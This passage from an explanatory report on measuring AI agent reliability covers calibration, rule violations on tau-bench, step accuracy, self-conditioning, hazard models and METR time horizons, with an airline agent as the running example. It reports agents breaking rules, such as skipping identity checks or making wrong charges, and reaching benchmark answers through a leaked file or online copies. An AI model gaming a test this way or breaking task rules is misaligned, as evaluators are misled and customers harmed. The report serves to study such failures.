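| Brier score, subtracted from 1 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the airline decide which requests a clerk should check. With agent D, the airline could send every request below 50% confidence to a clerk and catch all 20 failures.

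The team uses the Brier score alone as its overall measure of predictability. This avoids rewarding agent C too much, but the score also depends on how often an agent succeeds. An agent that always reported 95% confidence would score 0.28 if it completed 20% of tasks and 0.82 if it completed 80%, even though it would be no better at recognising its failures in the second case.

Asking an agent for its confidence is a crude method. According to a review of an earlier version of the paper, posted on the open research review site PREreview, such answers are often poorly calibrated and can change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues chose the method because ordinary users of commercial models can't inspect a model's internal computation. They acknowledge that a second model could judge the run instead, though this would cost more and take longer. The airline could try both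 methods and keep the one that better predicts failures on its own requests.

### Violations and their severity

*Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the rules the evaluator set beforehand. On τ-bench, the rules included verifying the customer's identity, charging the correct amount and making no changes without permission. An agent can complete a task and still break a rule, for example by skipping the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the right customer.

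GPT-4o read the record of each run, looked for violations and rated their severity. The team converted the ratings into weights of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 1 (high), and used the worst violation in each task. The metric for *harm severity* is 1 minus the average weight over the tasks with a violation. The combined safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × their average severity)

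In Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96.

Very different agents can get the same high score. An agent scores 0.99 if it commits violations with an average severity of 0.5 in 2% of tasks, low-severity violations in 4%, or high-severity violations in 1%. If the airline handles 10,000 requests a month, the third agent would commit 100 high-severity violations a month, and one might be a catastrophe.

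The weights make this problem worse. A violation with the highest weight counts only four times as much as a minor one, though deleting the airline's reservations would do far more harm than four minor overcharges. The instructions to GPT-4o also classify the exposure of personal data as high severity, with a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10, but the team's conversion gives these ratings only the medium weight of 0.5.

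Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint. Including safety would have raised GPT-5.5's overall reliability on τ-bench from 0.89 to 0.90, even though the agent broke a rule in about one task in sixteen. The airline would do better to report the number of violations of each type and describe the worst ones.

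### Results for 15 models

The team chose its metrics before running the experiments so that the results could not influence them. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 GAIA tasks and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. It left out 24 airline tasks in which Cuadron and colleagues had found errors. Each agent ran every task five times under normal conditions. The team used one scaffold for each benchmark and set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it.

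The models date from March 2024 to May 2026. In late November 2026, the tracker still listed no newer models, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The table lists six of the models in order of release, with their averages over the two tests.

| Model | Success rate | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Overall reliability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
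| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Consistency barely improved. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives outcome consistency scores from 0.58 to 0.84. Agents mostly chose similar types of action from run to run (0.71 to 0.90), but the order of those actions varied more (0.53 to 0.79). Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs differ more. Consistency also depended on the kind of work. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA.

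Most agents handled faults and altered interfaces well. Under injected faults, 14 of the 15 scored at least 0.95 on GAIA, which is unsurprising because so few calls failed. The exception was GPT-5.2, at 0.62. Rewording the prompt caused more problems, with GAIA scores ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. The team's explanation is that an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different web search, whereas τ-bench offers only a few valid actions.

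Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, and the best calibration score on GAIA was 0.97. Discrimination improved less. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average success rate of all 15 models, but Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google lists its discrimination as 0.57 on GAIA and 0.52 on τ-bench. Both scores are close to chance, so the model's confidence would be little help to a clerk deciding which bookings to check.

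Faulty answer keys can also distort these scores, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the grader marks its correct answer wrong. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability was 0.78 for the 26 sound tasks but 0.56 for all 50.

Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5, a later model, did so at a tenth of that rate. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

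### Does reliability lag behind success?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average success rate rose from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.85.

Comparing these increases directly exaggerates the lag, because Claude 3 Haiku's reliability score was already much closer to the maximum than its success rate was. Gemini 3.5 Flash closed about half of the remaining gap to the maximum in reliability and about three-quarters of the gap in success rate.

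The result also depends heavily on the weights. Between the same two models, consistency and robustness each rose by 0.05, while predictability rose by 0.38, so an evaluator who cared only about predictability would find much more progress than one who cared only about consistency. But part of the gain in predictability probably comes from the higher success rate, since the Brier score rises with success when an agent is overconfident. This supports the authors' view that agents have not become much more reliable in other respects.

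Models can score well on reliability by failing consistently, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku completed only 12.9% of GAIA tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest of any model because it failed most tasks every time. Another agent completed 25.7% of GAIA tasks and had the same overall reliability, 0.82, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 76.2%. If early models score well because they fail consistently, later models have little room to improve. pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

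A comparison of more capable models supports the authors' argument better. GPT-5.5 completed 62.8% of GAIA tasks, with an outcome consistency of 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a year older, completed 52.5% but had a higher consistency of 0.73. A higher success rate therefore doesn't guarantee more consistent results.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, so the way they fail still matters. They accept that an agent capable enough never to fail would also be reliable. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think success rates would need to reach 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering.

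Whether similar action sequences are desirable is also debatable. The airline's auditors may prefer an agent that always follows the same procedure, but customers won't care whether it calculates the fee before or after searching for flights. An agent that tries different routes may also cope better with an unexpected obstacle. Rabanser and colleagues agree that evaluators can leave this metric out where variety is useful. Without it, the consistency scores of Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash would be 0.75 and about 0.80, so the comparison between them would hardly change.

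The review on PREreview recommends the paper strongly but criticises its lack of guidance on choosing weights. It proposes a guide based on whether the agent's actions are reversible, whether people oversee it and how much is at stake. It also raises the concern that related metrics may count the same property twice. This is reasonable, since a rise in success from 80% to 95% on every task would increase both outcome consistency and, for most agents, predictability. The final version of the paper still uses equal weights by default and advises practitioners to choose their own.

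The review and the paper both note that two general-purpose tests cover only a small part of the work agents do. With 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for almost 4% of the success rate, so small differences on τ-bench may be luck. While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could reach the correct GAIA answers through a file in their working directory or copies of the test online, and blocked both routes. Such leaks can inflate consistency as well as success, because an agent that looks up the answer will get it right every time.

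The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgements, and the team leaves comparing these with human judgements to future work. The reviewer objects that an AI system should be used to assess the harm another causes only if its own reliability is known. Judging errors are unlikely to explain a fall in violations from 64% to 6%, but they could easily explain why GPT-5.5 appears slightly worse than GPT-5.2. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that GPT-5.2 broke a rule in 5.1% of tasks.

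Rabanser and colleagues also admit that progress in reliability may be slow only compared with the rise in success rates. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

An airline can choose an agent without settling this question, and the separate scores will help it more than the average. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash have nearly the same success rate, 79.5% and 80.8%. GPT-5.5 has better discrimination, at 0.72 against 0.52, so it may suit an airline whose clerks can check the requests it is unsure about. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke rules in only about 3% of tasks, and its violations were less severe on average, which matters more if nobody will check the work. The airline should repeat the tests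 on its own requests before relying on either difference.

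## Finding out why multi-step tasks fail

An airline that knows how often and how consistently its AI agent fails still has to find out why. The agent may have misread the fare rules, or it may have understood them but lost track of its plan halfway through. Both problems can leave the customer with the same wrong reservation, but the airline would fix them differently.

### How small error rates add up

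*Step accuracy* is the probability that an agent carries out a single step of a longer task correctly. If this probability is always p, and one mistake ruins the task, the agent completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to a success rate s and solving for t gives the longest task that the agent completes at that rate:

t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
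|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 11 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An agent with a step accuracy of 99% would complete 67% of rebookings that take 40 actions. To complete 95% of them, it would need a step accuracy of about 99.87%.

When a model's accuracy on each step is close to 100%, cutting its error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it extends the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

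### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that step accuracy stays the same throughout the task, whatever has happened so far, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake. Both assumptions are usually wrong.

Some steps are harder than others. Suppose the airline reads 200 runs and finds the first mistake in each that the agent never corrected.

| Step | Runs without a mistake so far | First mistakes here | Step accuracy |
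|---|---|---|---|
| Find the reservation | 200 | 2 | 99.0% |
| Read the fare rules | 198 | 4 | 98.0% |
| Look for a seat | 194 | 2 | 99.0% |
| Work out the fee | 192 | 24 | 87.5% |
| Get the customer's agreement | 168 | 2 | 98.8% |
| Change the record | 166 | 4 | 97.6% |
| Send the confirmation | 162 | 2 | 98.8% |

The agent completed 160 requests, or 80%. An accuracy of 96.9% on each of the seven steps would give the same total, but the airline wouldn't know from that figure which step to fix first. Raising accuracy on the fee step to 99% would lift the success rate to about 91%, while making the other six steps perfect would lift it only to 87.5%.

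Recovering from mistakes can matter even more. If an agent with a step accuracy of 99% notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, only 0.2% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 346. How much it can repair depends partly on the task. An agent can recalculate a fee, but it may be unable to restore a ticket it has cancelled.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

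Sinha and colleagues distinguish *planning*, which is deciding what steps to take and in what order, from *execution*, which is carrying them out. One of their examples is choosing a flight. The plan might be to check each flight's times and baggage allowance, apply any discounts, and then compare price and travel time. An agent with this plan could still apply a discount to the wrong fare.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by giving models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and replied with the new total. The dictionary supplied the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so a failure could not be due to the lack of either.

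The main experiment used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its step accuracy were constant, it would have to be about 95% to produce that many failures.

The researchers then tested the parts of the task separately. Models could look up numbers almost perfectly for many turns, and they could add pairs of numbers just as reliably. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers supplied directly, and it was lower still when they also had to look the numbers up. The main difficulty was keeping track of the total. Similarly, the airline's agent might read every fare correctly in a test of fares and still forget which leg of a trip it has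 already changed.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Otherwise, one early mistake would have made every later turn look like a new mistake. The airline should do the same, counting only one mistake if its agent chooses the wrong flight and then calculates the right fee for that flight.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

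Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The growing length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect with a correct history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes *self-conditioning*. They attribute it to the way language models learn to continue the text they are given, since text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

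They also looked for this pattern in failed runs that other researchers had annotated from more realistic tests. They estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the step is hard for it, and would have failed there with a clean history too.

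Telling a model to check its earlier answers didn't solve the problem. The Gemma models improved at first, but the checking used up the space available for the conversation. The Qwen models, which used reasoning in this test, hardly improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better, because a running total requires nothing older. The airline couldn't rely on that, since a customer may have ruled out early flights 20 messages ago. It could instead give the agent a short, accurate summary of the conversation.

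### Reasoning before each answer

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh at each turn. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

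Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. None of the models tested could reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the formula held, GPT-5's step accuracy would be about 99.99% and Claude's 99.95%, a difference that few tests of single steps could detect. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them.

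Later work shows that reasoning doesn't keep step accuracy constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, had models start with a number, multiply it by the first entry in one list, add the first entry in another, and continue down both lists. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted 100 such problems eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48, with the same first 24 steps in both versions. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task stopped there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when it continued to step 48. The corresponding gap for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was 31.5 points between tasks of 48 and 96 steps.

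In a follow-up with Qwen3-8B, most of the gap came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps from the same lists made little difference. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the gap. These are small models on an artificial task, but the result is a good reason for the airline to measure each step on requests of realistic length. An agent that calculates 99% of fees correctly in short requests may do worse when the fee is part of a long request.

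### A half-life for AI agents

Steps are hard to count outside such experiments, because one evaluator may treat "find the reservation" as a single step while another counts four database queries. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length as the time a human expert would take to do it. He proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute of that time.

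This is the same arithmetic as p^t, with minutes instead of steps. The agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of day-long tasks would complete 25% of two-day tasks. The task length for 80% success is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% time horizon. For 90% success it is about a seventh of that horizon, and for 99% about a seventieth.

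In METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks 59 minutes long and an 80% success rate on tasks 15 minutes long. The half-life model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% rate, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant risk of failure would fit if a task is a chain of smaller tasks that the agent must all complete, and the agent is bad at recovering from mistakes. Ord called the evidence suggestive and had not run a formal statistical test.

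The results of the people who attempted METR's tasks didn't fit the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the model, their success rate should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. They may have been better at correcting mistakes. Or the figures may have combined strong and weak performers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

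### Does the risk change during a task?

The *Weibull distribution* extends the half-life model by letting the risk rise or fall. It gives the probability of completing a task of length t as

exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the overall length scale and k, the *shape*, determines how the risk changes. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Here is what different shapes imply for an agent with a 50% length of one hour.

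| Shape k | Length at 80% success | Success rate at 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 | 9 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 | 3 minutes | 31% |

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had found shape parameters below 1, which indicate declining risk, for every model (mostly around 0.6) and for humans (0.37). Agents therefore do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% length, and worse on shorter ones.

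High success rates are still very hard to predict. For the agent in the table, the 99% length would be 52 seconds with a Weibull shape of 1 and about 3 seconds with a shape of 0.6. Ord notes that METR's usual logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% length 20 times as long. When METR compared several curves in March 2026, the Weibull predicted results on held-out tasks about as well as most of the logistic versions.

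A shape below 1 doesn't show that the risk falls during any particular task. Suppose half the airline's requests carry no risk of failure, while the other half carry a 2% risk at every step. Over all requests, the risk at the first step is 1%. By step 100, most of the difficult requests have failed, so the average risk among the remaining requests is only about 0.23%. The risk appears to have fallen by three-quarters, although it never changed for any request. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and Zhao proves the general result. A fitted shape of 0.6 sets only a lower limit on the shape within individual tasks, so the risk within them could be falling, constant or rising.

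Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task have the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. If the risk falls during a task, the chance that both short runs succeed should be lower, because each includes the riskier beginning. If the risk rises, it should be higher.

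Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data that applied this idea to groups of four runs. If the risk of failure were constant, the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time would be a quarter of the length at which a single run does. The measured length was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, which corresponds to a shape of about 1.6 and a rising risk. But this inference assumes that the first hour of a long task is as easy as a one-hour task. In Zhao's experiments, the same early steps were harder in a longer task, so the apparent rise could mean that long tasks are harder from the beginning.

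Checkpoints within a run give more direct evidence. If the risk of an error at each step is constant or falling, the chance of completing 48 steps is at least the square of the chance of completing the first 24. Qwen3-8B completed all 48 steps at a rate about 50 percentage points below that minimum, so its risk clearly rose during this task. The airline can make the same comparison by recording whether each run is still correct at a few fixed steps.

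### Knowing the right action without taking it

An agent may make a mistake at a step because it doesn't know what to do, or because it knows what to do but does something else. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed the second kind of failure in a *bandit* task, a standard test of decision-making named after slot machines. The model chooses one of several buttons 50 times and receives a random reward after each press. To collect as much reward as possible, it has to balance using the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

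The researchers asked Gemma2 27B to apply a well-known method for choosing which button to press. The method gives each button a score that combines its average reward with a bonus for having been pressed rarely, then presses the button with the highest score. The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

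When the software made the model try every button once at the start, the model performed almost as well as the method itself. This suggests that the model could use the information it had but tended not to collect more. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, narrowed the gap in smaller versions of the model. Gemma2 dates from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

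A model may also contain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifier ranked a dangerous medical case above a harmless one 98% of the time, while the model's answers identified only 45% of the dangerous cases.

### Separating misreading from bad choices

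In the bandit experiment, the researchers could compare the model's written reasoning with its action. Some agents, such as *System One models*, write no reasoning that could help explain a bad choice. These models receive a list of possible actions and return a probability for each, typically within a quarter of a second.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked such models questions to find out what they had understood. They collected 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and other agent tasks. In each situation, a model saw the goal, the history and the available actions, and chose the next action. It separately answered factual questions about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or whether the rules permitted a refund. It never saw its answer to one question while answering another.

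The study, published in October 2026, covered 17 fast systems, including some ordinary language models with reasoning turned off. GPT-6.1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, served as a reference. For four of the systems, the table shows the share of situations with each combination of results.

| System | Facts right, action right | Facts right, action wrong | A fact wrong, action right | A fact wrong, action wrong |
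|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 84.4% | 9.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 73.5% | 15.3% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| JEV | 66.0% | 17.3% | 10.4% | 6.4% |
| Kev-9B | 41.6% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.0% |

The five most accurate fast systems made 73–81% of their wrong choices after answering every factual question correctly. The share was 85% for GPT-6.1 and 49% for the much weaker Kev-9B.

These shares understate how much misreading matters. GPT-6.1 answered every factual question correctly in 94% of situations, so most of its errors were likely to fall there whatever their cause. But it was about three times as likely to choose the wrong action when it got a fact wrong (30% of situations) as when it got every fact right (about 10%).

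Some choices counted as errors were as good as the actions in the answer key. Li and colleagues found these by replaying the errors from three simulators and calculating the shortest way to finish from each point. Such choices accounted for 34%, 64% and 96% of the errors GPT-6.1 made in the three simulators despite having every fact right. In the customer-service situations, GPT-6.1 often wrote to the customer again when the key required it to make a change the customer had just confirmed. An airline might find this annoying, but it reflects caution rather than a failure to understand.

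### Do the tested facts determine the action?

A model can answer every factual question correctly and still lack a fact it needed for the task. Suppose an airline asks its AI agent whether a fare permits changes and whether Thursday's flight has a free seat. The correct answers are the same for two customers, but only one of them has agreed to the change fee. The agent should book her seat and ask the other customer whether they accept the fee. Neither question tests whether the agent knows who has agreed, so if it answers both correctly and then takes the wrong action, it may have misread the customer's reply rather than made a bad decision.

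Li and colleagues turn this into a check that doesn't require running any model. The evaluator groups all situations that share the same goal, rules and correct answers to the factual questions. If the same action is right in every situation in a group, the tested facts are enough to choose an action. If not, the evaluator has to add questions. With real data, she can never be sure she has seen every possible situation, so a pass is only provisional.

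The researchers built 1,200 situations in which the facts determined the right action. Each had four rules in order of priority, and the model had to apply the first one whose condition was true. JEV, a commercial System One model, read the relevant facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when it received the facts in a list without the history, but only 79% of the time when it had to work from the history. In about half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In most of the others, it acted on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules.

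Adding the correct facts to the history raised JEV's accuracy to 97%. Adding the same amount of irrelevant information lowered it to 75%, so the gain came from the facts rather than the extra text. JEV's own answers to the factual questions worked almost as well as the correct ones. When an ordinary program applied the rules to those answers, accuracy reached 99.6%. An airline with explicit fare rules could likewise use the model to read the customer's situation and a program to decide whether the change is allowed.

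GPT-6.1, by contrast, chose correctly in 93% of these situations, and most of its errors (60 of 86) involved misreading at least one relevant fact. Adding its own answers didn't help, because they repeated the misreadings. So the 85% from the larger set of situations can't be taken as the share of GPT-6.1's errors that come from bad choices.

Facts helped less in the household simulator, where the model had to work out what to do next without a list of rules. JEV chose correctly in 72% of 644 situations. Giving it all the relevant facts added 5 points, while telling it the next intermediate goal, such as fetching the cup or going to the sink, added 16. This suggests its main difficulty there was planning. Extra facts could also do harm. When Gemma-4-31B had already seen one of the objects it needed but not another, a list of unvisited places led it to keep searching instead of fetching the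 first object, and its accuracy in these situations fell from 66% to 34%.

Li and colleagues ran a test that is especially relevant to the airline. They changed one field in a customer's record so that company policy required a different action. Four of the strongest fast systems answered every factual question about the changed records correctly but switched to a different action in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases.

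All of these results concern single decisions with a fixed history. They don't show how often a bad choice would have ruined the whole task, since the agent might have recovered a few steps later.

### An order for diagnosis

The airline can combine these methods to diagnose its own agent. Suppose the agent completes 50 of 100 long requests that take about 40 actions each, such as rebooking a family after a missed connection. The airline has already corrected grading errors and fixed spurious failures, such as messages that the scaffold cut short. It then finds the first lasting mistake in each failed run and makes one change at a time, comparing each changed version with the original agent on the same requests.

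The airline first asks the agent, at the point of the mistake, a separate question about each fact that determines the right action. Wrong answers suggest that the agent misread something or lacked knowledge. If the answers are right, the airline adds them to the prompt and runs the request again to see whether the agent had failed to combine them.

Next, it supplies the plan, as a list of steps written by an experienced clerk. The list should give the steps in order but leave out their results, such as the fee. If the success rate rises, the agent can carry out a good plan but has trouble making one.

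The next test gives the agent a correct history. A clerk completes the first half of the request, and the agent takes over. If the agent does much better than before, its own earlier mistakes or a cluttered record may have been causing the later failures.

Finally, the airline gives the agent clear error messages, a way to undo changes and enough actions to try again. If its results improve, that shows the agent can repair some of its mistakes when the system lets it notice and reverse them.

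| Change | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50 of 100 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 49 of 100 |
| Facts supplied | 53 of 100 |
| Plan supplied | 74 of 100 |
| Correct history up to the halfway point | 72 of 100 |
| Error messages, undo and more actions | 56 of 100 |

Supplying the plan made the largest difference, so planning is probably the main problem. The gains of 3 and 6 requests could be luck, and the airline would need more runs to tell.

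An agent that starts halfway with a correct history has only 20 actions left. If it completes 50% of 40-action requests and its step accuracy is constant, it should complete √0.5, or 71%, of the second halves. A result of 72% is therefore no evidence that earlier mistakes were causing later ones. To test whether they were, the airline should run the same second half after two histories of equal length, one correct and one containing a few mistakes that don't affect the remaining work.

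Testing each change alone can also miss a cause. If the agent misreads the fare rules and plans badly on the same request, it may still fail when given only the facts or only the plan. So the airline should try the changes together on the requests that no single change fixed. Once it has chosen a permanent fix, it should measure the agent's success rate on new requests.

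## Measuring the length of task an agent can complete

The airline's agent handles rebookings, most of which take a clerk a few minutes. Its success rate on them does little to predict whether it could write next season's fare rules into the booking software, which might take a programmer a week. METR's time horizon measures short and long jobs on one scale, by how long they take a human expert.

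### Timing people, then testing agents

METR first collects tasks. For most of 2026 it used a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a task that takes programmers about eight hours, in which they speed up a program for trade executions by writing custom code for graphics chips while keeping all the program's functions.

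METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the *geometric mean* of the times of the successful attempts. For two attempts, that is the square root of the product of their times, so 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 2.5 hours, because a slow attempt raises it more.

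*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically make about four attempts at each task. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's estimate.

After elicitation and repeated runs of every task, METR fits a *logistic curve*, which predicts the agent's success rate p on a task of length t:

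p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit uses the values of h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The *slope*, β, determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

Some tasks are variations on one another, so METR groups the suite into about 80 families. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 has four times the weight of a single unrelated task instead of 16 times. To compute the confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs from its data and refits the curve each time.

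### From the 50% horizon to the 80% and 99% horizons

Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. Raising 1/4 to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.099, so the 80% horizon is 0.099 × 120 minutes, or about 12 minutes. For 99% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, and the same calculation gives a horizon of 0.00047 × 7,200 seconds, or about 3 seconds.

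The same curve gives the agent's predicted success rate at other lengths.

| Task length | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 78% |
| 1 hour | 60% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 30% |
| 40 hours | 14% |

A slope of 0.6 is realistic: METR's estimated time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, imply almost exactly that value. But a small error in the slope has a large effect at high success rates, as the next table shows for an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours.

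| Slope | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 minutes | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.6 | 12 minutes | 3.4 seconds |
| 0.7 | 17 minutes | 10 seconds |

This is one reason METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would also require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on. Even a few broken tasks would distort the result, because a perfect agent could not reach 99% on the short tasks if 2% of them were impossible. METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow in much the same way as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends.

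The 3-second figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the agent can do reliably. An airline that needs 99% success on ten-minute requests can test that directly by checking whether the agent completes 299 runs without a failure, the number calculated earlier.

### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human expert needs for the task, though people often take them to mean that the agent can work alone for that long. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

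An agent with a two-hour horizon on software tasks can't necessarily do other work that takes a person two hours. METR has found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ in length, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. An agent that can fix software faults that would take a person two hours might still fail at a ten-minute conversation with a stranded passenger.

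METR times people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or an employee in their first week. A clerk who has worked at an airline for years may change a ticket in 5 minutes, while an equally skilled clerk from another airline needs 25 minutes to find her way around the system. METR would count this as a 25-minute task. A manager who reads METR's horizons as her own experienced staff's hours will therefore overestimate the length of task an agent can complete.

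METR uses "long task" to mean something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. It would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share them out. Similarly, a clerk who handles 40 rebookings in a morning is doing 40 short tasks.

### Results up to the summer of 2026

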